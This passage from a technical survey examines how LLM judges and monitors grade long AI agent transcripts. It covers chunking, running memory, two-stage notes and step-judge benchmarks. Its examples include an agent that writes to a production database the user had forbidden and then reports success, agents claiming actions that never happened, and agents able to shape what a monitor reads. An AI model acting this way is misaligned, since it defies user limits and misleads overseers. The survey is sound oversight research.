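Content-based chunks improved results by 4 to 5 points with reinforcement learning but made almost no difference with supervised training. Xiong and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning is more sensitive to noisy, uninformative steps. But the judges trained with reinforcement learning also wrote out an analysis before giving a verdict, while the supervised judges did not. The gap may therefore arise because larger, self-contained chunks are more useful to a judge that reasons about them. Content-based chunking also produced fewer pieces and so needed 37% fewer labels, which matters because labelling the data for their 7-billion-parameter model took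 about two weeks on eight A100 processors.

The judge in this ablation always saw the problem and all the earlier reasoning, so the ablation tests the size and coherence of the graded unit but not how much information is lost by splitting a transcript. Similar rules for agent transcripts could keep a failed test and its repair together, but a coherent chunk would contain both step 4 and step 47 only if it covered most of the run. Letting the agent mark its own chunks would also give it some control over what the judge reads together, which is undesirable when the judge is looking for misconduct.

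### Overlapping windows

If consecutive windows share $o$ steps, any two steps at most $o$ apart appear together in at least one window. With windows of $w$ steps, the judge reads a long transcript about $w/(w-o)$ times, so a 10% overlap adds about 11% to the reading and a 50% overlap doubles it. *Train Short, Test Long* (2021), a paper on language modelling, illustrates the extreme case, where the window moves one word at a time. Covering eight words with a window of four then takes five passes, compared with two for windows that don't overlap.

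In the earlier variant of the billing run, the agent breaks a test at step 39 and repairs it at step 42. Windows of 20 steps with an overlap of 10 cover steps 1–20, 11–30, 21–40, 31–50 and 41–60. The fourth window contains both the break and the repair, but the third contains only the break. Under the any-failure rule, if the judge flags the third window, the run fails whatever the judge concludes from the fourth. Overlap therefore prevents this false alarm only if the designer also decides how to reconcile two verdicts on the same step.

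*Toward General Semantic Chunking* (2026), which concerns dividing long documents into topics, uses an overlap of about 10% and averages the predictions wherever windows overlap. For a recovered mistake, it would make more sense to trust the window that shows more of what came afterwards. For a violation that only one window reveals, averaging could hide a correct flag. (Extra looks also raise false alarms in general, as calculated earlier.)

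Steps 4 and 47 are guaranteed to share a window only if windows overlap by at least 43 steps. *Periscope* (Eltahir, Obayd and colleagues, 2026) tries to connect distant passages by having a model read every chunk twice. It arranges the chunks in a $K \times K$ grid, and the model reads each row (neighbouring chunks) and each column (every $K$th chunk). On a document-search benchmark, adding the columns raised the ranking score from 0.551 to 0.637, but accuracy on long-document questions rose only from 39.4% to 40.2%.

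Two chunks from different rows have only about a 1 in $K$ chance of sharing a column. If we cut the billing run into 15 chunks of four steps, with $K=4$, step 4 is in chunk 1 and step 47 is in chunk 12. One column contains chunks 1, 5, 9 and 13, and another contains chunks 4, 8 and 12, so the ban and the script would still never appear in the same row or column.

No published experiment seems to have varied the size of the overlap between chunks while a judge grades agent runs. *StepShield* varied how much history a step judge saw, which is a different question. Until overlap is tested, a designer can base its size on the distances between mistakes and their repairs in a sample of real runs.

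### Evidence on running memory

Evidence from other tasks suggests that running summaries lose a lot of information. In *Don't Scroll Back*, Min and Song (2026) studied long chats in which a short window makes sense only with earlier facts. They gave each method 1,024 tokens of memory and measured how often that memory held the facts needed to understand the window.

| Memory | Needed facts present |
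|---|---|
| Running summary | 36% |
| Summaries of segments, merged | 32% |
| Most recent turns, word for word | 41% |
| Earlier turns found by search | 54% |
| Search for what the window leaves unexplained | 70% |

The running summary covered the whole history but contained fewer of the needed facts than a plain copy of the latest turns. The final output was also less faithful to the conversation with running summaries than with recent turns (scores of about 0.74 and 0.89), so the summaries seem to introduce errors as well as omit facts. A judge with a larger memory and instructions to preserve rules and permissions would probably do better.

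Eltahir and colleagues also tested a chain in which a model reads one span at a time and passes a message to the next call. With a 4-billion-parameter model, the chain answered 32.0% of multiple-choice questions about long documents correctly and took 207 seconds per question. Their full method, which reads spans independently and then rereads the most promising chunks, reached 41.9% in 63 seconds. Reading the chain's spans independently and taking each answer's best score reached 39.4%, so much of the gap doesn't depend on the rereading or the columns. But many of these questions can be answered from one passage, which favours independent reading, and the two methods also extract answers differently.

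A second danger is that a memory carries an early misjudgment forward. Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in an earlier paper also called *Agent-as-a-Judge*, report what may be the only ablation of memory in judging. Their judge checked whether coding agents had met 365 requirements across 55 tasks, and a memory module let it consult its previous judgments. They expected the module to help, but it made the judge worse because one wrong judgment could lead to a chain of others. Their best version left it out. The result doesn't show that every running memory does harm, because theirs held verdicts, whereas STITCH's is meant to summarise the state of the run.

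The two kinds of memory can mix. STITCH's judge writes its scores and memory in the same call, so a remark such as "the agent has been careless" could enter the memory and make the next verdict harsher, even if the next chunk contains no mistakes. Nobody seems to have measured this bias in chunked judging. One precaution is to limit the memory to facts with step numbers, which a later judge or a person can check.

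A judge can also keep some of the earlier transcript alongside its memory. The 2026 survey *Agent-as-a-Judge* describes GUI-PRA, a step judge for agents that operate screens. GUI-PRA filters the recent history for relevance and summarises older steps only once the history grows long. This reduces repeated compression, but once older steps are summarised, the judge sees an old instruction only if the summary includes it.

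### Choosing between the designs

| Design | Reading cost | Parallel calls within a run | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cuts | Each step once | Yes | Separates an action from its output, or a mistake from its repair |
| Cuts at events or changes of purpose | Each step once, plus the cost of finding boundaries | Yes, after placing the cuts | Keeps distant facts apart |
| Overlap | About $w/(w-o)$ times each step | Yes | Keeps distant facts apart and can give conflicting verdicts on one step |
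| Running memory | Each step once, plus reading and writing the memory | No | Drops a detail, carries an error forward or biases later verdicts |

Cutting after observations adds almost no overhead and has no obvious drawback compared with fixed-length cuts, so it is a sensible default even without an ablation to support it. A small overlap between chunks also adds little overhead if the pipeline can reconcile duplicate verdicts.

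Running memory slows judging because each call has to wait for the one before it. Thirty ten-second calls take five minutes in sequence but about ten seconds in parallel. The delay matters most when a judge has to stop a live agent. A team grading thousands of finished runs can process many of them at once, so the accuracy of the memory matters more than the delay.

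## Two-stage judging, where a final judge reads notes on each piece

A numerical combination rule uses only the local verdicts, so two runs with the same local verdicts get the same result, whatever happened in them. In two-stage judging, a first judge writes a chunk note $z_k$ on each piece $x_k$, and a second judge reads all the notes together with the task $g$:

$$z_k = J_1(x_k, C_k), \qquad \hat{y} = J_2(g, z_1, \dots, z_K).$$

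STITCH's final reduction and Anthropic's hierarchical summarisation (covered in a later section) both work this way. The final judge can overrule a flag on a mistake that the agent later fixed, weigh one serious finding against several trivial ones, and connect a rule in one note with an action in another.

The final judge can't recover a fact that no note contains. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026), which analyses how agents shorten their own histories, points out that a summary written before a question arrives can't depend on that question. This applies equally to chunk notes and to a running memory.

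### How CRATE judges phone tasks

Yang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Trajectory Evaluation for Mobile Agents via Step-Level Consequence Reasoning and Aggregation*, describe CRATE, a two-stage judge for agents that operate phones. A run consists of a task $I$, actions $a_1, \dots, a_n$ and screenshots $s_0, \dots, s_n$, where $s_i$ shows the screen after action $a_i$. For each step, a vision-language model (one that reads images as well as text) writes two short descriptions:

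$$(c_i, e_i) = \text{VLM}(s_{i-1}, a_i, I).$$

Here $c_i$ describes anything on the screen relevant to the task, and $e_i$ describes what the action did. The prompt forbids guesses and details added to make the screen fit the task. The calls are independent, so they can run in parallel.

The model is given only the screen from before the action, so it has to infer the effect. If a tap does nothing because the app has frozen, the model may wrongly note that a page opened. Its next note should describe the actual screen, so the second judge can spot the contradiction.

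The second judge receives all the notes, the task and the last screenshot:

$$o = \text{VLM}\big(\{(c_i, e_i)\}_{i=1}^{n}, I, s_n\big).$$

It lists every condition the task states, looks for direct evidence that the agent met each one, and fails the run if any condition is unmet or unclear. This applies the any-failure rule to the task's conditions instead of the transcript's pieces, so a longer run doesn't automatically create more chances for a false alarm.

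In one example, the task required opening two articles and the agent opened only one. No single step looks wrong in such a run, but the second judge could count the articles in the notes. A judge that read all the screenshots in one call passed the run.

### What the notes changed

Yang and colleagues tested CRATE on 116 runs from AndroidWorld, a benchmark that checks results with software, and on 62 real-phone runs that people labelled. The successes were 27 of the AndroidWorld runs and 24 of the phone runs. The judges were Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an open-weight model, and GPT-4o.

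CRATE had the highest accuracy in all four combinations of model and dataset. With Qwen it correctly judged 93.0% of the AndroidWorld runs and 83.9% of the real-phone runs, and with GPT-4o 90.4% and 80.6%. But a rival judge that read only the final state of the phone reached 91.2% and 82.3% with Qwen, so CRATE judged only about two more AndroidWorld runs and one more real-phone run correctly.

The kinds of error differed much more than accuracy did. The table gives counts for the real-phone runs, calculated from the published scores. The second and third rows are ablations that use CRATE's final prompt with different evidence.

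| What the final judge reads | Qwen: false passes (of 38) | Qwen: false alarms (of 24) | GPT-4o: false passes (of 38) | GPT-4o: false alarms (of 24) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step notes and last screen (CRATE) | 8 | 2 | 7 | 5 |
| All screenshots and actions | 26 | 0 | 8 | 5 |
| Last screen only | 2 | 9 | 1 | 13 |
| All screenshots, with SPA-Bench's judge | 29 | 0 | 14 | 3 |
| Final state, with A3's judge | 4 | 7 | 3 | 10 |

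Replacing the screenshots with notes cut Qwen's false passes from 26 to 8 but removed only one of GPT-4o's. The notes seem to have helped mainly because Qwen handled many screenshots badly, passing almost everything when given them all at once.

The final judge accepted many more good runs with the notes than with the last screen alone, but it also accepted more bad ones. The notes gave the better balance, with a Youden's J of 0.71 against 0.57 for Qwen and 0.61 against 0.43 for GPT-4o. A team that wanted clean training data and had plenty of runs might still reasonably prefer the last screen, provided it didn't care how the agent reached the result.

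Neither ablation replaces the final judge with a fixed rule applied to local verdicts, so these results don't show that a second judge beats the any-failure rule. CRATE's safety version, CRATE-S, could have tested this because its first stage also labels each step as risky or not. But its second judge doesn't see those labels, and the published comparison doesn't apply the any-failure rule to them.

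That version also shows that notes can make a judge stricter without making it much better. On 102 safe and 102 unsafe runs, GPT-4o missed 49 unsafe runs when it judged the screenshots and actions directly, and only 10 with notes. But it also flagged about two thirds of the safe runs, up from 30%, so Youden's J rose only from 0.22 to 0.24. With Qwen, J rose from 0.13 to 0.42. Neither stage of CRATE-S is given the task, so the judge can't tell what the user had authorised. This may explain some of the false alarms.

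Notes may help less with newer models. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* tested the SPA-Bench judge on 931 phone runs and found that its accuracy rose from 80.1% with Qwen2.5-VL-72B to 90.6% with GPT-5-mini. A plain one-call judge, given up to 48 small screenshots, reached 90.8% with GPT-5-mini. But only 12 of the 931 runs had more than 48 screenshots, so the result is weak evidence about runs that come close to filling a judge's context window.

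### WebJudge and later systems

The final judge can also read some of the original material. *An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) introduces WebJudge, which judges agents that browse the web. WebJudge extracts the key requirements from the task, then describes each screenshot, rates its relevance from 1 to 5, and keeps those at or above a threshold. The final judge reads the task, the requirements, the kept screenshots and the full list of actions. Because it sees the kept screenshots directly, a bad description can't distort them, though a bad relevance rating can still keep a screenshot from reaching it.

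Xue and colleagues compared WebJudge with human labels for six agents on 300 tasks. WebJudge agreed with people on 83.6% of runs when it used GPT-4o and 85.7% when it used o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. With o4-mini, a judge that read all the screenshots reached 78.7%, and one that read only the last reached 79.5%. With a smaller model trained to select the screenshots, WebJudge reached 87.0%. On runs by Operator, OpenAI's browsing agent, WebJudge's agreement stayed fairly high up to 80 steps, while the other two methods' agreement fell sharply.

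Despite those agreement rates, WebJudge passed many failed runs. People judged that Operator succeeded on 61.3% of tasks, while WebJudge with GPT-4o put the figure at 71.8% and agreed with people on 81.8% of runs. These figures imply that it passed about 37% of Operator's failed runs and rejected about 6% of the successful ones. With o4-mini, the implied rates were about 17% and 16%.

Later systems are more accurate than WebJudge. The Universal Verifier, as described earlier, made fewer false passes than WebJudge even when both used GPT-5.2. *WebRetriever* (2026) reports 97.0% agreement for its judge, NavEval, on three of the agents that Xue and colleagues studied, against 87.0% for WebJudge with o4-mini. NavEval uses a newer model, but it also reads the requests that web pages send, which can prove that a filter was applied. This extra evidence may account for much of the gain.

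WebJudge is still in use, though. *StructAgent* (2026) measures success with a similar judge, which agreed with people on 129 of 150 runs and wrongly passed 7.

On the 931 phone runs, WebJudge with GPT-5-mini was right 87.6% of the time, 3.1 points less than the plain one-call judge, and used 20 times as many tokens. But its published precision implies that it passed only about 8% of the bad runs, against 14% for the plain judge. It was less accurate overall because it rejected about 16% of the good runs, against 5%. The extra tokens could be worthwhile if passing a bad run does more harm than rejecting a good one.

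### The billing run with two kinds of notes

Suppose the first judge reads the 60-step billing run in its three chunks and writes these notes:

- Chunk 1: The agent investigated the fault. No problem found.
- Chunk 2: The agent edited the billing code and fixed a failing test. No problem found.
- Chunk 3: The agent ran a script and reported success. No problem found.

Each note is a fair summary of its chunk, but none mentions the user's ban or the change to the database. The second judge therefore has to pass the run, as a numerical rule would.

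Now suppose the first judge has to record every standing instruction and every resource that the agent changed, whether or not anything looks wrong.

| Chunk | Facts | Open question | Provisional verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Step 4: the user forbids changes to the production database. The agent changes nothing. | None | Pass |
| 2 | Step 21: an edit to the billing code breaks a test. Step 24: the agent repairs it, and the test passes. | None | Pass |
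| 3 | Step 47: a script writes to the production database. Step 60: the agent reports success. | Did the user allow the write at step 47? | Pass if allowed |

The second judge can compare step 4 with step 47 and fail the run, even though no chunk received a clear flag. If the script had changed only a test copy, the third note would record that instead, and the second judge could pass the run. The second judge can also ignore the broken test at step 21. None of the numerical rules separated the good version of this run from the bad one.

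CRATE would need different prompts to do this, because its second judge lists only the conditions in the original task, not instructions that arrive during the run.

### What a note should contain

A useful note has four parts: facts, step references, open questions and a provisional verdict.

**Facts** in the notes should cover the user's instructions and permissions, lasting changes to files, data or accounts, amounts that may need adding up, and errors and their repairs. *AndroidDaily* (Sui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar list for phone tasks. Its judge records the agent's actions, confirmed facts, the items the agent is working on, comparisons such as prices, and anything blocking progress. Its final stage checks required actions, output quality and forbidden acts, and it agreed with people 87.4% of the time. A note should also separate what the transcript shows from what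 the judge infers. For example, "the script exited without an error" is a fact, but "the script updated the totals" may be an inference.

Instructions need special care because models tend to leave them out of summaries. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, examined summaries from 44 real coding sessions, written when the agent's context filled up. The summaries dropped 6.2% of the user's feature requirements but 36.8% of the instructions about what not to touch. In a separate experiment, the first summary dropped about one of three rules on average, even though the model was prompted to keep constraints.

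These summaries were meant to help an agent continue its work, and a judge's notes might preserve instructions better. But a ban on touching the production database is the kind of instruction the summaries lost. As with the chunk judges, the safest fix is to give the second judge the user's messages word for word.

Each fact in the notes should include the number of the step it came from. The final judge can then put events in order, so it can tell, for example, that a ban at step 50 does not make a write at step 47 a violation. The number also lets a judge or a person check the fact against the transcript.

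The first judge should note any open questions, meaning what it would need to know to decide. Suppose chunk 3 contains an address, and only the settings file from step 9 shows that it belongs to the production database. Calling it "a database" in the notes would hide the problem, so the first judge should write down the address and ask what it belongs to. The second judge then knows what to look for.

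**Provisional verdict.** A local verdict helps when a chunk contains a complete error, such as a password sent to an outside address. It may also bias the second judge, just as verdicts in a running memory can mislead later judges. The verdict is easier to overrule if it comes after the facts and includes a reason. CRATE's notes contain no verdicts, so good results are possible without them.

### Errors that the second judge can't see

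The main objection to this design is that the second judge can't tell when a note is wrong or incomplete. To catch the violation in the billing run, one note must keep the ban, another must keep the database write, and the second judge must connect them. If each of these three steps independently succeeds 90% of the time, the procedure catches the violation 73% of the time. If the notes keep the ban only 63% of the time, as in the coding summaries, the rate falls to 51%. Copying the user's messages ensures that the ban is kept, which raises the rate to 81%.

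CRATE fails a run when a condition is unclear, which gives some protection against notes that omit evidence, but only for things the agent had to do. If a note doesn't mention that the agent sent a required email, the second judge will probably reject a good run. But if the note leaves out a banned action, the run looks compliant and wrongly passes.

Mistakes in the requirements can also carry over between stages. Rosset and colleagues found that models often invented criteria the task never stated, and that later stages could not easily correct them. They also score each run twice, with and without the screenshots, so that a difference between the scores can reveal when the agent claims something the screen contradicts.

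Few studies directly measure how errors carry over from one stage to the next. *CoCoReviewBench* (2026), which uses a staged pipeline to settle disagreements about reviews of scientific papers, found that the later stage scored 16 percentage points lower when an earlier stage had made a mistake. However, most of the final errors had other causes, and some papers may be hard at every stage, which could explain part of the gap. The pipeline's early stages classify and group comments, which probably loses less information than summarising a chunk of an agent's run.

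Citing the source is one reply to the objection, though citations alone have not helped much in long-document summarisation. In *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization*, Ou and Lapata (2025) had a model summarise chunks and then merge the summaries, and they checked the claims in the merged summaries of one book by hand. They found that 59.1% of claims were correct with plain merging and 60.0% with citations added. Supplying relevant source passages alongside the summaries raised accuracy to 72.7%, but replacing the summaries with passages lowered it to 48.8%.

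The figures for plain merging and for added passages are both consistent with summaries of only 22 claims, so the gain from passages could be as little as three claims. Automatic comparisons with expert summaries also favoured using both, though by a smaller margin. This suggests that a judge's notes should include the original text of the most important steps, not just their step numbers.

The second reply is to let the judge go back to the source. *MemGUI-Bench* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) does this for phone agents. A first judge sees the actions and the last three screenshots, and passes runs that obviously succeeded. For the other runs, a model describes every step, and a second judge reads the descriptions with a warning that they may be incomplete. If the second judge can't decide, it must list the steps it needs to see, and a third judge receives the screenshots from those steps.

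On 78 runs from SPA-Bench, the version chosen for regular use had an F1 score of 95.9, against 88.2 for the best version of SPA-Bench's own judge in the same table. On 256 runs of the paper's own memory-heavy tasks, it scored 81.2, and more than one in six of the runs it passed had failed the task. A version that cost three times as much reached 93.1. These scores are for whole pipelines, so they don't show how much the reopening contributed.

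The judge also needs a reason to reopen a piece. *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026), a study of coding agents that continue from shortened histories, notes that an agent unaware of what was removed "has little reason to look for it". In the billing example, three notes report no problem, so the second judge would have no reason to open step 47, even if it were allowed to.

A designer can instead require the second judge to open every step that changed a lasting resource, plus a random sample of steps whose notes report nothing. The random sample would also give an estimate of how often the first judge leaves things out. This takes less compute than letting the judge navigate the whole transcript freely, but software has to identify the changes from the tool calls, because a list drawn from the notes would miss any changes the notes left out.

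## Tests of step judges against human labels

Numerical rules and two-stage judging both depend on how well the first judge assesses each piece. Two datasets from 2026 test this on single steps. For AgentProcessBench, people labelled every step of 1,000 agent runs, and judges tried to reproduce the labels. For Counsel, people graded the flags that judges had raised, along with the judges' written reasons.

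### AgentProcessBench

*AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) draws 50 tasks from each of four benchmarks. HotpotQA questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles, and GAIA has harder research questions that require web searches. BFCL tests tool calls over a series of user requests, and τ²-Bench simulates customer service under a written policy. Five agents, from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to GPT-5, attempted every task. Their runs contain 8,509 steps in total.

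Annotators gave each step one of three labels:

- +1 if the step is correct and moves the task forward, which includes noticing and correcting an earlier error.
- 0 if the step is reasonable but has little effect, such as opening a valid web address that returns an error.
- −1 if the step is wrong or harmful, such as misreading a tool's output, breaking a policy, or repeating a failed action without changing anything.

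After a −1, every later step that depends on the mistake also gets −1, until the agent corrects it or moves to an unaffected part of the task. Suppose an agent misreads a price at step 3, uses it in correct sums at steps 4 and 5, and rereads the page at step 6. Steps 3 to 5 get −1 and step 6 gets +1. Under this rule, correct work based on a mistake gets no credit, but three −1 labels may represent a single mistake.

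Two people labelled each run and agreed on 89.1% of steps (a Cohen's kappa of 0.767, which corrects for chance agreement). They could see labels proposed by three language models, which may have made them agree more often. A separate group relabelled 100 runs without seeing the models' labels and matched the original labels on 84.1% of steps. A judge that scores in the mid-80s therefore matches the original labels about as well as a new group of people does.

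The 20 judges each read a whole run in one call and labelled all its steps. The table gives two scores for each judge. Step accuracy is the share of its labels that match the human ones. First-error accuracy is the share of runs in which the judge and the annotators put the first −1 on the same step or both found no error. "Thinking" models write out reasoning before they answer.

| Judge | Step accuracy | First-error accuracy | Step accuracy, thinking | First-error accuracy, thinking |
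|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash-Preview | 78.3 | 55.0 | 81.6 | 65.8 |
| GPT-5.2-Chat | 74.8 | 61.1 | – | – |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 71.4 | 56.8 | 75.9 | 62.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 71.4 | 55.2 | 72.8 | 59.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 70.1 | 58.3 | 71.0 | 57.5 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-2507 | 65.0 | 43.9 | 68.5 | 52.0 |
| Qwen3-4B-2507 | 58.9 | 44.4 | 60.0 | 44.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.1 | 40.7 | 63.2 | 46.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 55.9 | 38.9 | 58.8 | 44.1 |
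| LLaMA-3.3-70B | 54.4 | 42.1 | – | – |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 52.3 | 40.2 | – | – |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 35.3 | 37.5 | – | – |

Step accuracy makes the judges look better than they are, because most steps are labelled +1. Going by the published label shares, about 63% of all steps are +1, so a judge that approved everything would score about 63%. Eight of the twenty models scored lower than that. On BFCL, where about 77% of steps are +1, only three models scored higher than a judge that approved everything would. Even the best judge put the first error in the wrong place in about a third of runs.

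Longer runs were harder to judge. On the longest quarter of runs in each dataset, step accuracy was 4 to 13 points lower and first-error accuracy was 11 to 22 points lower. These runs are still short compared with the long transcripts this report covers, as even the longest group, failed τ²-Bench runs, averages only 16 steps.

Fan and colleagues found that Gemini and the largest Qwen3 thinking model both gave +1 too often, Qwen3 especially. Under the any-failure rule, this bias causes false passes. Both models were worst at neutral steps, which they mostly mistook for +1. The value of an exploratory step often depends on what comes later, such as whether the agent uses the page it opened. The prompt may have made such steps harder to judge, because it told judges to assess each step only on the information available at the time. But only about 5% of steps are neutral, so mislabeling all of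 them would lower a judge's accuracy by about 5 points.

Any-failure would be a poor rule for deciding whether an agent succeeded even if the step labels were perfect, because successful τ²-Bench runs average 12.6 steps, of which 8% are labelled −1, or about one per run. The mean is also flawed, because the weakest agent had the lowest success rate but a fairly high share of correct steps. It often gave up before it could make more mistakes.

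### Using step labels to choose among runs

Fan and colleagues also tested whether step labels help a judge choose the best of eight GAIA runs. The first method in the table takes the first run the judge considers successful. The second takes the run with the largest share of +1 steps, and the third uses that share to choose among the runs the judge considers successful.

| Judge | Outcome verdict | Share of +1 steps | Both |
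|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 37.7 | 47.2 | 43.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 35.9 | 49.1 | 50.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 47.2 | 45.3 | 49.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 56.6 | 54.7 | 64.2 |
| Gemini-3-Flash-Preview | 56.6 | 54.7 | 58.5 |

Adding step labels to the outcome verdict improved every judge's score. A majority vote with no judge scored 49.1%, and a perfect selector would have scored 77.4%. The percentages are all consistent with a test of 53 questions, which would mean the gains ranged from one question to eight, so their size is very uncertain.

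The same test compared labels with and without error propagation. When the judges assessed each step independently, DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking fell from 64.2% to 50.9% and Gemini from 58.5% to 52.8%, while plain DeepSeek-V3.2 rose from 49.1% to 52.8%. Propagation seems to help only if the judge can tell which later steps depend on a mistake.

### Counsel: grading the reasons as well

A judge can flag the right step for the wrong reason, and AgentProcessBench would count that as a success. Pisupati and colleagues built Counsel to catch such cases. Their judges see only what the agent could see at each step. Three experienced data scientists, who could read the whole run, graded each flag as "spot on", correctly placed but poorly reasoned, or "should not have flagged". On the 15 runs that all three graded, they agreed well (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.78, where 1 is perfect).

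The dataset has 225 runs from two benchmarks, τ-bench's retail customer-service tasks and DA-Code's data-analysis tasks. The table pools the counts from both.

| Judge | Flags | Spot on | Right step, poor reasoning | Should not have flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, high reasoning effort | 430 | 58% | 26% | 16% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, low reasoning effort | 453 | 35% | 24% | 41% |
| Qwen3-235B | 248 | 60% | 27% | 13% |

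GPT-OSS did much better with more reasoning. At high effort, it put 362 flags on the right step, up from 266, and raised 68 unwarranted flags, down from 187. Qwen3's flags were about as reliable as those of GPT-OSS at high effort, but only 216 of them were on the right step, so it missed many errors that GPT-OSS found. The share of all errors that each judge caught is unknown, because the annotators graded only flags and didn't search for errors that every judge had missed. They also saw each critique before grading it, which may have made them more lenient.

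About a quarter of the flags were on the right step but for a poor reason. This doesn't affect a numerical rule, which counts only the flags. In two-stage judging, though, the poor reason goes into the chunk note and could mislead the second judge.

A flag in Counsel also doesn't mean the run failed. Under the prompt, judges had to report any error, including merely inefficient steps such as an unnecessary repeated lookup. If a designer applied the any-failure rule to these flags, one inefficient step would fail an otherwise good run.

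### Three questions about step 21

People often disagree about a step because they are answering different questions about it. In the billing example, the agent breaks a test at step 21, fixes it at step 24, and runs a script at step 47 that alters the production database even though the user had forbidden it.

| Question | Step 21 | Step 24 | Step 47 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this step correct? | No | Yes | No, because the user forbade it |
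| Does it help? | Perhaps, if the failed test taught the agent something | Yes | Perhaps, if the script completes the fix |
| Can the task still succeed after it? | Yes | Yes | Yes, if success means only that the billing fault is gone |

A judge will flag step 21 if it checks only whether steps are correct. If it checks only whether the task can still succeed, it won't flag step 21, but it may not flag step 47 either.

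Monte Carlo labels are used for the third question, and they depend on which model continues the work. In *Beyond the First Error*, Yang, He and colleagues (2025) had two models finish the same mathematics solutions from each step. The two models' labels matched on only 79% of steps, and on a smaller share in longer solutions.

AgentProcessBench combines the first two questions. It would give step 21 a −1, and steps 22 and 23 as well if they built on the broken edit. It would give step 24 a +1. The prefix labels that Jia and colleagues use in mathematics would mark every prefix that ends at steps 21 to 60 as containing an error, even though the agent fixed the mistake at step 24.

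### Why the first error is a poor guide to long reasoning

Developers usually train process reward models on all the steps of correct solutions, but only on the steps up to the first error in wrong ones. This training data includes few examples of a solver making a mistake and then fixing it, which modern reasoning models often do. In solutions to problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, Yang and colleagues counted an average of 12 words that signal reflection, such as "reconsider".

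One test ran three reward models on two sets of solutions. In one set every step was correct, and in the other the solver made mistakes and corrected them. All the solutions reached the correct final answer, so each rejection was a false alarm.

| Reward model | False alarms, no mistakes | False alarms, corrected mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 2% | 12% |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 7% | 41% |
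| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 21% | 73% |

Yang and colleagues then had OpenAI's o1 label the steps after the first error using two rules. Under error propagation, a step that builds on an earlier mistake is also wrong. Under error cessation, a step is correct if it repairs the mistake or starts a sound new approach. Human checkers accepted 96.3% of o1's labels and reasons, compared with 66.8% of GPT-4o's.

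A 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on these labels had an F1 score of 0.828 on single steps, compared with 0.768 for the best rival. But the test labels followed the same rules as its training labels, which put models trained on other labels at a disadvantage. When the models chose among 64 solutions to each of the 500 problems in MATH500, the new model chose a correct solution 81.6% of the time and the best rival 77.8%.

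There is strong evidence that first-error models misjudge corrected reasoning, but weaker evidence that labels after the first error caused this improvement. In a smaller comparison, a model trained on complete solutions got 79.2% on MATH500, and one trained on the same solutions cut at the first error got 78.0%. A third, trained on cut solutions with extra ones added to make up for the lost labels, also got 79.2%. On 30 AIME problems, the three models solved seven, six and five.

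Later corrections can also show a judge where the earlier mistake was. In *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026), the judge searches the rest of the solution for a correction and marks a step wrong if the correction repairs a flaw in that step. *Good Learners Think Their Thinking* (He, Mu and colleagues, 2025) starts where the solver admits a mistake, traces the mistake back to its cause, and assesses the steps in between. This requires less skill than solving the problem, because the solver has often explained what went wrong.

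For agents, the method also needs a check that the repair worked. He et al. count reflective steps as correct so that training doesn't discourage reflection, but an agent can write "fixed" without having fixed anything. In the billing run, the passing test after step 24 is the evidence of repair.

### Exploration and backtracking

Agents also make mistakes because they don't yet know their environment. *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (Qiu, Du and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that guesses a column name in a data file, gets an error message, and then looks up the right name. General reward models often gave such steps low scores even in runs that reached the right answer. But when an agent claimed to have drawn a buffer zone on a map, they approved the step because the code ran without an error, even though the zone was missing from the image.

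This combination is particularly bad in an agent judge, because the judge then penalises visible, harmless errors and misses silent, serious ones. On DABStep, a data-analysis benchmark, six general reward models choosing among 16 runs were right 24% to 34% of the time, compared with 38% for a majority vote.

Qiu and colleagues trained a judge that can run code to check results. It scores a correct step 1, a correctable error 0.5 and an irrecoverable error 0. The judge reached 40.9%. The 0.5 score added only 0.4 to 1.8 points over the same kind of judge without it, so most of the improvement over the general models came from other parts of the design. The 0.5 score also doesn't record whether the agent recovered from the error, only that it could have.

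Labellers need to separate exploration from failures the agent couldn't have avoided. When a setup step fails because of a network timeout or missing package, *CodeTracer* (2026) has annotators mark it incorrect only if the agent could have avoided the problem. Rosset and colleagues give each run a process score and a separate outcome verdict, so an agent that finds the right product but is stopped by a login page can get credit for its process even though it fails the task.

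Backtracking is easier to measure when evaluators know a correct solution. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) tracks the distance $D_t$ between a coding agent's edits and a correct repair. The distance starts at 1 and falls to 0 when the edits reproduce the repair. The amount of backtracking at time $t$ is

$$b_t = D_t - \min_{s \le t} D_s,$$

or how far the agent now is from its own best earlier state. If the edit at step 21 undid some correct work, $b_t$ would rise there and return to zero once the agent restored it. This needs no judge, but it measures only progress on the code. The change to the production database at step 47 wouldn't affect it.

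### Mistakes that a repair doesn't cancel

A judge that never penalizes mistakes that the agent later corrects will pass some bad runs. Suppose an agent emails a customer's records to the wrong person, notices, and then sends them to the right one. The agent has completed the task, but the wrong person still has the records. Fan and colleagues cite irreversible actions like this as a reason to judge agents differently from mathematical reasoning.

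Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, argue that no later success should offset a serious breach of procedure. They had GPT-5 check runs by three agents on τ-bench for six kinds of violation, including breaking policy, misreporting data and claiming actions that never happened. Between 27% and 78% of the reported successes contained at least one violation. The share of tasks on which the agents succeeded in all four attempts was 18% to 58% before these checks, depending on the agent and domain, and 2% to 24% after them.

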